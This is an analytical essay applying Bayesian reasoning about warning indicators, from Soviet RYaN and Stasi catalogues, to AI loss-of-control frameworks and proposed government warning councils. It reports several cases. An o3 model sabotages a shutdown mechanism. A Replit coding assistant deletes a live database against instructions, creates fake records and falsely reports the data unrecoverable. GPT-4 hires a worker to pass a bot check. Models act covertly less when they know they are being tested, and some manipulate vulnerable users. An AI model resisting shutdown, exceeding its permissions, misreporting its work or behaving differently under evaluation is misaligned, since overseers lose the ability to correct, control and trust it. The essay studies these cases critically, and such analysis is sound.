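The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took its method directly from military intelligence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites Patton's article and keeps the distinction between an indicator and an indication. Its list draws on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis exercises.

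The list has seven indicators. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues a goal while appearing to follow its instructions. Deception means systematically creating false beliefs, and manipulation means exploiting vulnerable people or weak supervision. Self-preservation covers attempts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition covers attempts to gain tools, permissions or human help beyond what the operator allows. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that produces good results in training but the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

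Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared, and they describe eleven groups of findings. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In another, a program that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game ran past coins that researchers had placed in the middle. Other evidence is weaker. About 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files had security flaws, which they count as goal misgeneralisation, but they also note that models copy flaws from public code, and they give no comparable figure for human programmers. None of the eleven groups is labelled as unauthorised resource acquisition. However, they list recruiting people through manipulation under that indicator, and one group includes GPT-4 hiring an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

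They then sort the evidence into six warning levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system or context |
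| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

The levels leave much to judgement, as one of the framework's own cases shows. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect the case with deception, self-preservation and scheming, which points to level 4 under their rule for three or more converging indicators. The assistant had also hidden what it did and caused measurable harm. But the researchers call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2.

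Semicolons and a final "and/or" separate the criteria, so it is unclear whether one is enough or several must hold. The three indicators also overlap. A model that hides a mistake is deceiving its operator, may be trying to avoid correction and may appear to be scheming, so one cover-up can count three times.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level. Their evidence rules out levels 0 and 1, because the Replit case happened in real use, but the choice between levels 2, 3 and 4 depends on how one reads the criteria. They acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, that the danger may come by a route nobody has foreseen, and that by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in wide use. They still argue that a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a national security priority. Grabo had made a similar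 argument about Pearl Harbor, but with a specific precaution in mind. The framework's levels are meant to help organisations agree on responses, but it leaves the specific measures to later publications, so for now it is a list of indicators with a scale and contains no tripwires.

### Proposals for a government warning system

During an evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) called this a warning shot and urged better information flows and a stronger government capacity to evaluate emerging risks. In August, the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) made a more detailed proposal. The article has no byline, but its writer mentions having led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, which fits Jen Easterly.

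The article proposes an AI risks council in which technical leaders from the main American AI companies would meet weekly with senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new AI abilities, including intelligence about Chinese developers. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals was, and what the government should do if it were true. A classified assessment would set out several scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one White House official with the power to order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The writer thinks the council needs no new agency or law, and points to an earlier programme in which competing companies shared sensitive information about cyberattacks.

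The council resembles the old Watch Committee, except that one official would be responsible for deciding what to do about its reports. That would address Grabo's complaint about warnings that never reached anyone able to act. The council's leading question is more debatable, because starting from the most dangerous story each week could make the council lose credibility in the way Grabo feared. Requiring evidence against each scenario would partly guard against this.

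The article supports its case with four disasters that followed ignored warnings: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. These examples show that missed alarms can be terrible, but they don't show how often similar warnings came to nothing, which readers would need to know to judge how readily a council should act.

The American government had already taken some steps towards oversight. In June, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) described an executive order on government review of new models, which President Trump had signed after abandoning a version with a longer review. Another measure was a benchmark for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the White House later said the framework had been finished on schedule, but did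 not disclose its contents or reviewers. Secrecy may make a benchmark harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether its threshold is sensible. The firm also reported that the administration had substantially scaled back Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for cybersecurity information.

### A part-by-part comparison with RYaN

The AI lists have the same basic parts as RYaN, but different people do the watching and the lists lead to different actions.

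| Part | RYaN | Anthropic's policy | Loss-of-control framework | Proposed council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 197 outward signs in the 1984 catalogue | Four thresholds | Seven kinds of behaviour | Incidents, near misses, new abilities and foreign intelligence |
| Collectors | Mainly KGB officers abroad | Company experts, with some outside review | Researchers who gather studies and incident reports | AI companies and government officials |
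| Scoring | No known weights or trigger | Mostly judgement, with numbers for AI research | Levels 0 to 5 | Scenarios with evidence for and against |
| Recipient | The head of KGB foreign intelligence and, by one account, the Politburo | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | AI companies, researchers and policy makers | One White House official |
| Response | No entry tied to a known military response | Safeguards, reports and, in one scenario, delay | Left to later publications | Tests, an emergency response or referral to the president |

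The lists are most alike in their scoring. None has a formula that turns observations into a probability of danger, so the alarm depends on how a few people interpret mixed evidence. Anthropic opens that interpretation to more criticism than the KGB did, since hundreds of its employees can see the full argument, while KGB officers abroad did not receive the catalogue their reports were meant to serve.

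The items on AI tripwire lists differ from the KGB's warning signs because they can be tested repeatedly. A developer can run the same model through the same task a hundred times, change one condition and compare the results, whereas a KGB officer who saw many official cars at the White House could not repeat the meeting without a crisis and count the cars again. Tests of how a model will choose to behave are less reliable than tests of what it can do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated, so a good result may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

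The collectors also have different interests. KGB officers looked for danger in an enemy, whereas a developer looks for it in its own product and bears much of the loss if it finds any. This gives the developer a reason to overlook real warnings as well as to avoid false alarms.

A false alarm should usually do less harm under a developer's policy than under RYaN. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it may spend money on unnecessary security or delay a useful product. A mistake by the KGB could have contributed to a nuclear war if the "retaliatory measures" in its London directive included a pre-emptive strike.

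The proposed council falls between these cases. It could have American models tested, and it could download Chinese models with published weights. It would have to rely on intelligence reports for foreign developers' unreleased models, and this part of its work would most resemble RYaN.

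## Why long lists of weak signs give false alarms

Neither the KGB nor the writers of the AI lists had a formula for turning matched items into a probability of danger. Such a formula exists, and CIA analysts began testing it for warning in the late 1960s. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes the version they used. Analysts start with the odds that the danger is real and multiply them by a number for each new observation:

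new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An observation's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable it is if the danger is real than if it is not. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, their arrival has a ratio of 2 and doubles the odds of war. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The starting odds come from the *base rate*, which is how probable the danger is in a given period before anyone looks at the signs.

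### One sign of a rare danger

Suppose a rival government prepares an attack in one month out of every 1,000. Analysts watch for a single sign, which appears in 90% of the months with preparations and 5% of the months without them. These numbers are invented, and the sign is probably much more reliable than most entries on the Cold War lists were.

Out of 100,000 months, 100 would involve real preparations, and the sign would appear in 90 of them. It would also appear in 5% of the other 99,900 months, which is 4,995 false alarms. So the analysts would see the sign 5,085 times, and the danger would be real in 90 of those cases, or 1.8%. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%) gives new odds of 18 to 999.

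The 90% is how often the sign appears when the danger is real. People can easily confuse this with the chance that the danger is real when the sign appears, which is fifty times smaller. The sign is still useful, because seeing it raises the probability of the danger about eighteenfold. But the analysts would get about 55 false alarms for every true one.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If the analysts had initially put the chance of an attack that month at 5%, the same sign would have raised their estimate to 49%. The KGB's computer model of relative strength could have mattered partly for this reason. If officials had taken a low Soviet score to mean that an attack was fairly likely, an ordinary sign would have alarmed them far more than it should have.

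Surprise nuclear attacks and losses of control over AI have no long record from which to calculate a base rate, and experienced people can disagree enormously about how likely they are. In August 1969 several American intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. On 30 August six senior CIA analysts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack in September. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* gives their estimates as 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. No attack came. That doesn't prove the lower estimates wrong, since events with a 20% chance usually don't happen, but the range of estimates shows that the analysts' shared evidence left the question largely unsettled. One more sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 would have moved an analyst at 20% to 33% and the analyst at 85% to 92%.

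### Signs that share a cause

More signs can help a great deal if they are independent. Two signs are independent if the appearance of one makes the other no more likely in a safe month, and likewise in a dangerous month. Analysts can multiply the ratios of independent signs. The table continues the invented example with three signs that each have a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| What the analysts see | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of real danger |
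|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.1% |
| One sign | 18 | 1.8% |
| Two independent signs | 324 | 24% |
| Three independent signs | 5,832 | 85% |
| Three signs that always appear together | 18 | 1.8% |

The last row is the case to worry about. The three signs might be cancelled speeches, closed streets around government buildings and tighter security at military bases. A bomb threat in the capital could produce all of them in one afternoon. If the three always come together, the second and third add no information to the first. The chance of danger then stays at 1.8%, but an analyst who treats the signs as independent will report 85%.

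The estimate can be badly wrong even if the signs share only some of their causes. Suppose they are independent except that a tenth of each sign's false alarms come from events, like the bomb threat, that set off all three. All three would then appear together in about 0.5% of safe months instead of about 0.01%, and the chance of danger after seeing them would be about 13% instead of 85%. If half of each sign's false alarms came from such events, the chance would be under 3%. An analyst who doesn't know how often bomb threats or exercises set off several items at once therefore cannot tell whether the chance of danger is 85% or 3%.

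American analysts knew about this problem. Ramsey and Boerner recommended grouping related indicators and treating each group together, though they had not done so in their own experiment. *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* (Webb, 1969), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, included the correlations between signs in its model of how people judge them. Reports, like events, can share a cause. Webb pointed out that colleagues who talk before signing their reports may give the recipient a false appearance of agreement.

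Each week during September 1969, the CIA analysts listed the events that had affected their opinions, and the organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. For example, one analyst might list a Soviet attempt to find out how Washington would react to a war with China, while another listed a "war-related contact" between American and Soviet officials. Both entries described the same event, so the organisers put it on the master list once. Fisk admits that it was sometimes hard to include everything the analysts had mentioned and still keep the events independent.

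The analysts then estimated how probable each event would have been if war was coming and if it was not, and the organisers calculated the chance of war from their answers. The calculated figure stayed below the analyst's own intuitive estimate all month for five of the six, and above it for the one who had started at 85%. Since there was no war, the calculation did better than intuition for those five, but any method that lowered everyone's estimates would also have done well that September. Zlotnick had recognised that little changes in most weeks, so researchers would need a great many trials to learn whether a method can detect the rare surprise.

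Zlotnick also described how earlier signs can make later ones less informative. Suppose a large country has threatened a small neighbour, put forces on alert and filled its newspapers with hostile propaganda. By then, the only believable alternative to invasion is severe pressure that stops just short of it. Troops would move to the border in either case, so a movement that might have had a ratio of 2 in a quiet year now has a ratio of about 1. This reasoning is correct, but it can lead analysts to miss an invasion. Afterwards, the troop movement looks like the clearest warning, and critics ask why the analysts ignored it.

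Using a few good, separate signs reduces both missed preparations and false alarms compared with relying on a single sign. If the three signs in the example are independent, analysts could raise the alarm whenever at least two of them appear. They would then miss 3% of real preparations instead of 10%, and would have false alarms in 0.7% of safe months instead of 5%.

### A list with 292 entries

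The East German catalogue had 292 indicators by 1986. Suppose that each one independently matches something innocent in 1% of months. That rate is invented, and it is low for entries like officials working on Sundays. The chance that none of the 292 matches in an ordinary month is 0.99 to the power of 292, or about 5%, so at least one will match in about 95% of ordinary months. For the 226 items that the Stasi described as covered, the figure is about 90%.

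A match somewhere on the list is therefore almost useless as evidence. Even if an enemy preparing for war were certain to set off at least one item, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 divided by 94.7 (the unrounded figure), or about 1.06. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a match would raise the chance of danger from 0.1% to 0.106%.

At least three of the 292 items will match in 56% of ordinary months. If the watchers had named three particular items in advance, the chance of all three matching in a safe month would be one in a million. An analyst who picks out three items after they match, and notices how well they fit together, may mistakenly think the one-in-a-million figure applies.

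Watchers could instead count the matches and raise an alarm when the total is unusually high. They would expect about three matches in an ordinary month, and would see eight or more in about 1% of such months. Suppose that every item became twice as likely to match before a real attack, the ratio in Zlotnick's example. An alarm set at eight matches would catch only 23% of real preparations, and after each alarm the chance of danger would be about 2.3%. So even with the unrealistic assumption that they are independent, 292 weak signs do scarcely better than the single good sign at the start, and they miss far more attacks. If the signs share causes, they do worse, because one exercise or one tense summit can produce eight matches by itself.

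The catalogue also contained items that would rarely have an innocent explanation, such as crews distributing nuclear weapons to their units. A watcher who saw that should ignore the total number of matches. A long list is weak because it mixes such items with dozens of ordinary ones and doesn't show how much each should count.

### How much probability an action needs

A probability of 1.8% is too small to prove anything, but it may be large enough to act on. That depends on how much harm the action would do if the alarm were false and how much harm it would prevent if the alarm were true.

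Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the extra loss from failing to act when the danger is real. Someone who acts risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and someone who waits risks an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose illness is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with *B* in place of *L* and *H* in place of *C*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a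 patient for malaria even when the disease is not very likely, because malaria can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, derived the same threshold for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He asked how likely an American attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, and called this probability the "critical risk". In his analysis, *C* is the difference, for the Soviet side, between peace and a war it starts. *L* is the difference between a war it starts and one in which it is struck first.

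The next table measures a country's losses in invented units, with 0 for peace and 100 for being struck first. The precaution in the first row is calling missile crews back from leave, which causes a small loss but would make the country's forces much harder to destroy.

| Action | *C* | *L* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the crews | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Strike first, when most enemy missiles would survive to retaliate | 90 | 10 | 90% |
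| Strike first, when few enemy missiles would survive | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A 1.8% probability is more than high enough to justify recalling the crews, but far too low to justify an attack. In the second row, even the 85% probability from three independent signs is too low, because a needless first strike causes nearly all of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

The third row shows why Ellsberg thought vulnerable weapons were dangerous to both sides. If one country's missiles are easy to destroy, the other gains more by striking first and needs less certainty that it is about to be attacked. Two independent signs would then be enough. Every warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs, and Ellsberg warned that if the critical risk were low enough, a Soviet attack could look like a rational response to them. He advised putting missiles where they could survive, such as on submarines,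 so that a false alarm would not tempt either side to strike. On this analysis, the damage a bad checklist does depends partly on factors outside the list, such as how vulnerable the weapons are.

Even for an inexpensive precaution, *C* has to include any harm the precaution could cause. If the rival sees the crews returning to base and takes it as a sign of attack, *C* includes the resulting danger as well as the crews' train fares.

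AI developers face a similar range of choices. Keeping more detailed logs of what a model does is a small precaution, like recalling the crews, and a very small chance of a serious problem can justify it. Justifying an indefinite halt to a company's most advanced work takes a higher probability, or a much larger loss that the halt would prevent.

### What a 5% chance can justify

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a national security priority. At 5%, an action is worth taking if the loss it averts is more than nineteen times the loss from taking it needlessly. Giving the problem serious attention easily meets that test, because meetings, research and better incident reports would waste very little compared with the losses in a catastrophe. The argument would work just as well at 0.5%.

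The argument does not go much further than that. The researchers do not give a period for the 5%. A 5% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 0.04% a month, while a 5% chance every month adds up to 46% in a year, and these call for very different responses. The researchers also do not offer 5% as an estimate or calculate it from their seven indicators. They argue only what would follow if the chance were 5%, so a reader can accept the argument without learning whether the incidents they collected make the chance 5%, 50% or 0.05%.

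The rule also requires a separate calculation for each measure, because *L* is only the loss that the measure would prevent. If a new licensing system would prevent a tenth of the expected harm, only that tenth counts in its favour.

When the worst case is human extinction, the rule is a poor guide to drastic action because *L* and *C* are both huge and uncertain. *L* is so large that the rule appears to justify almost anything, however improbable the danger, if the person using it forgets that drastic measures can also end in disaster. An attack on a rival's AI programme, for example, could start a war, which would make *C* enormous too. The rule still gives a clear answer about precautions with a low *C*.

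Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the stakes. The upper warning levels in the loss-of-control framework make this mistake easy, because one criterion for them is that measurable harm has occurred. Someone who took a higher level to mean a higher probability, and then multiplied by the size of the harm, would count the harm twice.

### Items that match whatever happens

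Seeing a sign should raise the estimated chance of danger only if not seeing it would lower that estimate. In the first example, the chance of danger rises from 0.1% to 1.8% in the 5% of months when the sign appears, and falls to about 0.01% in the other 95%. The average over all months must still be 0.1%, because analysts cannot expect to become more worried merely by looking. So one can test any item on a list by asking what observation would count against the danger. If no observation would, a match should not count as evidence for the danger.

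Several entries in the Stasi's April 1986 supplement do badly on this test. One is "limitations or increase of transit travel" between West Germany and West Berlin. Others cover an interruption or large increase in visits to East Berlin by American, British and French soldiers, and a withdrawal or increase of West German border forces. The Stasi also listed both the reinforcement of selected Western intelligence officers stationed abroad and a reduction in such officers' activities.

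The next table shows with invented figures what happens to the evidence when a rise and a fall become one item.

| Transit travel this month | Ordinary months | Months before a war | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls noticeably | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Rises noticeably | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Stays about the same | 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| Rises *or* falls noticeably | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

On these figures, a fall is modest evidence of war and a rise is fairly good evidence of peace. A single item that counts either one as a match has a ratio of 1.1, which is close to useless. An officer who reported a rise as a match would also be treating evidence of peace as a warning of war.

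The supplement nearly included the third row too. Its signs for Western intelligence services include both an increase in all kinds of spying on the Warsaw Pact and "efforts to maintain the usual activity routine" when other events suggest activity should rise. In a crisis, then, Western services could match an entry by becoming busier or by carrying on as before. If every possible outcome matches, the chance of a match is 100% whether war is coming or not, and the ratio is exactly 1. Webb illustrates this with an apocryphal story about Freud's secretary, who was considered anxious if she came to work early, compulsive if she came on time, and hostile if she came late.

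The East German entries have some merit, but they lack the date, place and record of what usually happens that would make them informative. A government planning a surprise might well keep its spies to their normal routine, and if watchers know from earlier crises that activity always rises, its failure to rise is a sign. Travel might increase at one stage of the preparations, as families leave, and stop at another. Someone who knew which change to expect, and when, could have written a much better item.

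The Stasi understood part of the problem. In its report, it called it a proven axiom that officers can evaluate unusual events only against a normal situation they have watched continuously. One of its projects for the year was to pick out especially unambiguous "key indicators". But it was still collecting as many indicators as possible, and it proposed a new supplement every year. The first supplement has 44 main entries. If each matched innocently in 1% of months, they would raise the expected number of innocent matches from about 2.9 a month to about 3.4.

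The Americans also had entries of this kind, such as the pair on harsher and softer propaganda. But Ramsey and Boerner's scale ran down to −2, so a rater could mark a development as evidence against a surprise attack. The analysts in Fisk's experiment could also use the absence of an event as evidence. For example, they could record that the Soviet Union had called up no reservists that week, and an analyst who expected a call-up before any attack would lower his estimate. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September, one analyst took it as a strong sign that there would be no war, while the analyst who had started at 85% considered it irrelevant. The others could see where they disagreed with him because they had all written down their probabilities.

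### The same test for AI

Insecure code, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count as goal misgeneralisation, is one of the weakest items in the loss-of-control framework. A model with a dangerous hidden goal would produce it, but so would a model that merely imitated the flawed public code in its training data. Unless the two would produce flaws at different rates, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so finding insecure code is almost no evidence of a hidden goal.

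The item may even point the wrong way. A model capable of escaping human control would probably be a very good programmer, and its ordinary code might contain fewer mistakes than that of a harmless predecessor. A falling rate of flaws would then be the more worrying trend, and the item would match whether the rate rose or fell, like the East German entry on transit travel. Insecure code is a problem for the people who run it, because attackers can exploit it, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model is pursuing a goal of its own.

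The experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism is a much better warning sign, because it could have come out differently. If the model had allowed the shutdown every time, researchers would have had some reason to worry less. They could also test whether the model had just misunderstood which instruction took priority. When they made it clear that shutdown did, some models sabotaged it less often but did not stop entirely, so confusion probably explained only part of the behaviour.

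Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret, because a scheming model would also appear to follow its instructions. Taken alone, this reasoning has the same flaw as the East German entry about normal routine, since a watcher who relied on it could never be reassured. But there is evidence that the worry is justified. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models act covertly less often when they know they are being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a study which found that models can learn to manipulate the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it while treating everyone else properly. A tester who tried such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. A clean result from that test should therefore reduce concern a little. It should reduce concern much more if the model could not recognise the test and the users were chosen for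 their vulnerability.

The Replit assistant's three matches also share a cause, since they all came from one cover-up, so they are much closer to the last row of the table of signs than to the row with 85%. Three matches would deserve more weight if they came from separate tests, for example if a model hid its errors in one, resisted shutdown in another and sought forbidden access in a third. Even then, the matches would partly share a cause if the model had learned all three habits from a single flaw in its training.

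### Broad lists as guides to collection

The people who write long lists can reply that this arithmetic misses their purpose. They want the list to show collectors where to look, as Patton wanted his to, and do not expect a match to prove anything. They think it's better to look in too many places than to overlook the one that matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, where indicators help intelligence services decide what to watch for and what to collect. On this view, insecure code belongs on the list because somebody should examine it, whatever it turns out to mean.

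Webb gives another argument for a broad list. Someone forging a Rubens will paint robust, pink women but may not think to copy the way Rubens painted ears, so experts catch the forgery by checking common details that are easily overlooked. An enemy who knows the obvious signs of war can likewise hide or fake them, but will find it harder to control many small ones. Webb thinks the list can be incomplete, but it needs enough unobvious signs that an adversary can't make it useless with deliberate false alarms. He treats indicators as evidence, never as proof, and expects them to reduce only some of the uncertainty.

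The rule for acting partly supports this defence. Checking something usually takes little effort, so even a tiny probability of danger can justify it. If a KGB officer saw an unusual number of official cars at the White House, it made sense to find out what meeting was taking place, even though the cars had a likelihood ratio near 1. With about three innocent matches a month, a service could follow up every one.

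The defence fails when people treat the matches themselves as the result. An officer who finds out that the cars belonged to guests at a state dinner should cross the item off. If he instead reports the number of cars, and someone at headquarters adds it to two cancelled speeches and a busy blood bank, they are using the list to count weak signs rather than to guide collection, with all the errors that such a count produces.

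## How reporting duties make a list confirm itself

A KGB officer who learned that the cars outside the White House were there for a state dinner could leave them out of his report only if his superiors would accept an empty one. The KGB residency in London had to report on some RYaN tasks at least every two weeks, and Moscow had made clear what it expected to hear. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who secretly worked for the British, thought these duties had created a loop in which headquarters asked for alarming signs, officers reported them even when they doubted there was any threat, and the alarmed headquarters then asked for more.

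### The evidence for each step

Moscow's request is the best-documented part. Before Gordievsky moved to London in June 1982, a KGB specialist on NATO briefed him on RYaN. According to Fischer, the specialist mentioned recruiting well-placed agents but emphasized things officers could see for themselves, such as lights burning late in government offices and the movements of important people. Oleg Kalugin, another former KGB officer, remembered a "paranoid cable" from Andropov in 1981 about the growing threat of nuclear war. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, also quotes the KGB's annual report for 1981 on new measures to prevent "a possible sudden outbreak of war by the enemy".

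There is less evidence that officers reported signs they did not believe in, but it comes from more than one person. Gordievsky wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), that his colleagues were sceptical but none wanted to "lose face and credit" by contradicting headquarters. Moscow had told the residency to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. According to a book extract, CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You’ve Never Heard Of*, nobody dared to point out the mistake. The head of the residency, Arkadi Guk, thought Moscow's demands "ridiculous" and made only a show of complying.

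Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington residency, recalled that President Reagan's announcement of a missile defence programme in March 1983 suited RYaN beautifully. He said officers then no longer needed to "peek into windows, count cars and cut facts out of whole cloth". The museum takes this remark from a book by the historian Richard Rhodes. The remark implies that officers had been inventing facts, but does not show how many or how often. In East Berlin, Markus Wolf considered the work a burdensome waste of time but wrote that these orders, like any others, were not open to discussion.

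The reports could have frightened people in Moscow, since Shvets recalled that they went into the Politburo's briefing books. Fischer also cites Sergei Tarasenko, a Soviet foreign ministry official, who said that a deputy minister showed him a top-secret KGB paper in late 1983. It reported that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and might try to destroy Soviet command centres. The ministry had to suggest a political response to the Politburo, and Tarasenko and his colleagues proposed leaking that Moscow knew of the plans and was not afraid. This is good evidence that the KGB was sending alarming conclusions to Soviet leaders, but Tarasenko did not say whether they came from RYaN reports. However, the historian Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that Gordievsky himself repeatedly said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.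 If the professionals who read the reports at headquarters also discounted them, the loop would have been weak at this point.

The last step, in which alarming reports lead headquarters to ask for more, has the least support. Moscow told its residencies in February 1983 that RYaN had acquired "an especial degree of urgency", but it linked the urgency to the American Pershing II missiles due in West Germany that year. The missiles are enough to explain that increase. The KGB expanded the programme again in July 1984, for unknown reasons. Unredacted suggests that this may have been a reaction to false alerts from RYaN the previous November, but the notes of the Soviet and East German meeting where the expansion came up do not mention any such alerts.

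### One witness and many books

Gordievsky was for a long time the West's only source on RYaN, and Fischer thought his information on it was accurate. British intelligence questioned him 150 times after his escape in 1985, took 6,000 pages of notes and found no significant errors. But in 1984 he had told the British about a supposed spy at their listening station in Cyprus. The authorities arrested eight servicemen and held them for a year, but the case collapsed when his information proved wrong. He also believed that RYaN had begun to wind down in mid-1984, when the KGB was actually enlarging it.

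Miles counted four publications that provide most of the evidence for a near-war in 1983: a journalist's book on defectors, a history of the KGB, a collection of documents and Gordievsky's autobiography. He argues that all four are essentially versions of Gordievsky's recollections. The same is true of much that has appeared since. The museum, CrimeReads and the essays that Schaefer and colleagues published all describe the vicious circle, but they rely on the same witness. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" of anxiety and reporting, but its details about RYaN probably came from Gordievsky too.

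The National Security Archive reports that some historians describe research on the war scare as an "echo chamber" that suffers from "circle reference dependency". Fischer later wrote that most commentators had been "mesmerized" by the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts, and he called himself the most culpable.

The archives confirm that the programme existed and was large, and that its managers had doubts. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin of the KGB spoke to Wolf about "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf noted that someone would have to keep assessing whether a development amounted to a crisis. Unredacted infers that both men feared a false warning might lead the Soviet Union to strike first, but their words could also reflect an ordinary worry about Western deception.

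This evidence makes Gordievsky's loop a believable account of how officers abroad behaved, but his description of how Moscow reacted to them is still mostly his opinion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a KGB officer in London and an East German agent in Bonn each report lights on late at the local defence ministry. If both were watching the windows because Moscow had asked them to, their agreement shows mainly that they had the same instructions, even though the reports seem independent. Treating reports that share a source or a prompt as separate pieces of evidence is *double counting*, the same mistake as multiplying the ratios of signs that share a cause.

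The KGB created the conditions for this mistake when it required the East German catalogue to conform strictly to the KGB's five areas. A duty to report makes the problem worse. If an officer will send something worrying every two weeks whether or not war is coming, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way, however dramatic its contents.

*Circular reporting* is a more deceptive version, in which a claim returns to its origin by another route and looks new. For example, the KGB might mention increased activity at an American base in a summary for East Berlin, and an East German officer might repeat it in an assessment that reaches Moscow as apparent confirmation. The two services exchanged RYaN reports, so this could have happened, but the published files contain no clear case.

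The exchange also came too late to explain much about 1983, because systematic East German collection began only in 1985. Before then there was a less formal channel. In July 1981 Andropov asked Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, to assess NATO's preparations for war. In September 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov told Mielke that Andropov, who was officially on holiday, spent half of each day reading information, including material from East Berlin. Nobody has shown that this material contained answers to RYaN's questions.

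### The loop as a formula

Suppose a real event, such as an unusual troop movement, leads officers to send 10 alarming reports. Headquarters becomes worried and asks more questions, which lead to 5 more reports. Those 5 cause half as much new worry as the first 10, which leads to another 2.5. If each round continues to produce half as many reports as the one before, the total approaches 20.

In general, let *s* be the initial signal and *g* the fraction of itself that each round of alarm produces in new reports. The total is

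*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + *g*³*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before it, and the total grows without limit.

| *g* | Total reports from an initial 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

When *g* is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the number of reports. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, even if nothing outside has changed. Headquarters could correct for the loop if it knew *g*, by multiplying the number of reports by 1 − *g*. But if it receives 100 reports and believes *g* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, it will conclude that 50 of them reflect the outside world, when only 10 do.

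The value of *g* is the product of how much reports increase alarm, how much alarm increases demands and how much demands increase reports. If each of these is 0.9, *g* is about 0.73 and the loop multiplies the initial signal by about 3.7. If headquarters is sceptical and the first factor falls to 0.1, *g* falls to about 0.08 and the loop adds less than a tenth to the initial signal. Scepticism in the field has no such effect if the officers send their reports anyway, so the missing evidence about headquarters matters much more than Guk's private opinion.

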